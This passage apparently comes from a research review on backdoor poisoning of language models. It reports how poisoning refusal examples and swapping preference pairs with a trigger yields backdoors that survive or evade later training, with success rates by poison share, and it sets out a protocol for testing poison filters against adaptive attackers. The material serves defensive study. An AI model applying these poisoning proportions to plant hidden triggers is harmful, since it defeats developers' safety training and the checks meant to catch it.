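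Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested only this combination would conclude that later training had removed the backdoor.

The results were different when the attacker also poisoned the preference data by adding the trigger to prompts and swapping the better and worse answers. The table gives the results for the smallest model after direct preference optimisation.

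| Poisoned refusals | Swapped preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison between the fine-tuning data and the preference data worked slightly better than putting 1.5% into the preference data alone, but only with the right split. Each percentage is a share of its own dataset, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of poisoned samples. In the fine-tuning data, 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 examples.

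The contrast was sharper with an older method that trains a separate reward model on the preference data and then uses it for reinforcement learning. Swapping 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

A developer who checks each training stage separately, assuming the others are clean, could approve two datasets that are dangerous together. It is safer to test the finished model and to consider what poisoned samples in each dataset could do if an earlier stage were also poisoned.

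Sanderson and colleagues present this as a threat from several attackers, but their strongest results used the same trigger at both stages. That fits one attacker with access to both datasets, or several who agreed on a trigger. When the triggers differed, the later-stage trigger dominated. The fine-tuning trigger had only a small effect after direct preference optimisation and no measurable effect after reinforcement learning.

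A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can also help. When Sanderson and colleagues put clean direct preference optimisation between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning backdoor could no longer be revived. But Hu and colleagues found with agents that later training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. The results may differ partly because Sanderson and colleagues' preference data was about harmful requests, the same behaviour their backdoor changed.

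### How to test a filter

Several filters in earlier sections, such as SPECTRE, worked well until someone designed poison to evade them. A filter therefore needs a test along these lines:

1. Choose the filter's threshold and measure its false positive rate on clean data.
2. Give an attacker the filter and its threshold, and let them revise the poison.
3. Without filtering, measure how well the revised poison works and how much more of it the attacker needs.
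4. Filter a realistic mix of clean and poisoned data, and report the true and false positive rates.
5. Train several models on what remains. Compare them with models trained on clean data and on data from which the same number of samples was removed at random.

The second step requires a new attack. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their defence, EPIC, but they tested it only on older attacks. TrojAI kept its test models secret, so teams couldn't tune their detectors to those models. This is a good test of whether a detector works on unfamiliar models, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker has studied the detector.

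Retraining is necessary because the true positive rate can be misleading. TraceGuard, for example, removed most of the ToxicTextCLIP poison without weakening the attack. A filter can also miss some poison but leave too little for the attack to succeed.

Draganov and colleagues did much of this for Phantom Transfer, although they trained only one model for each combination of student, target and defence.

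Evaluations should also measure how much weaker an attack becomes when attackers adapt it to evade detection. TraceGuard missed nearly all the adapted BadCLIP++ poison, but the attackers had hidden that poison mainly by making it ineffective, so the miss rate alone doesn't show that the filter is useless.
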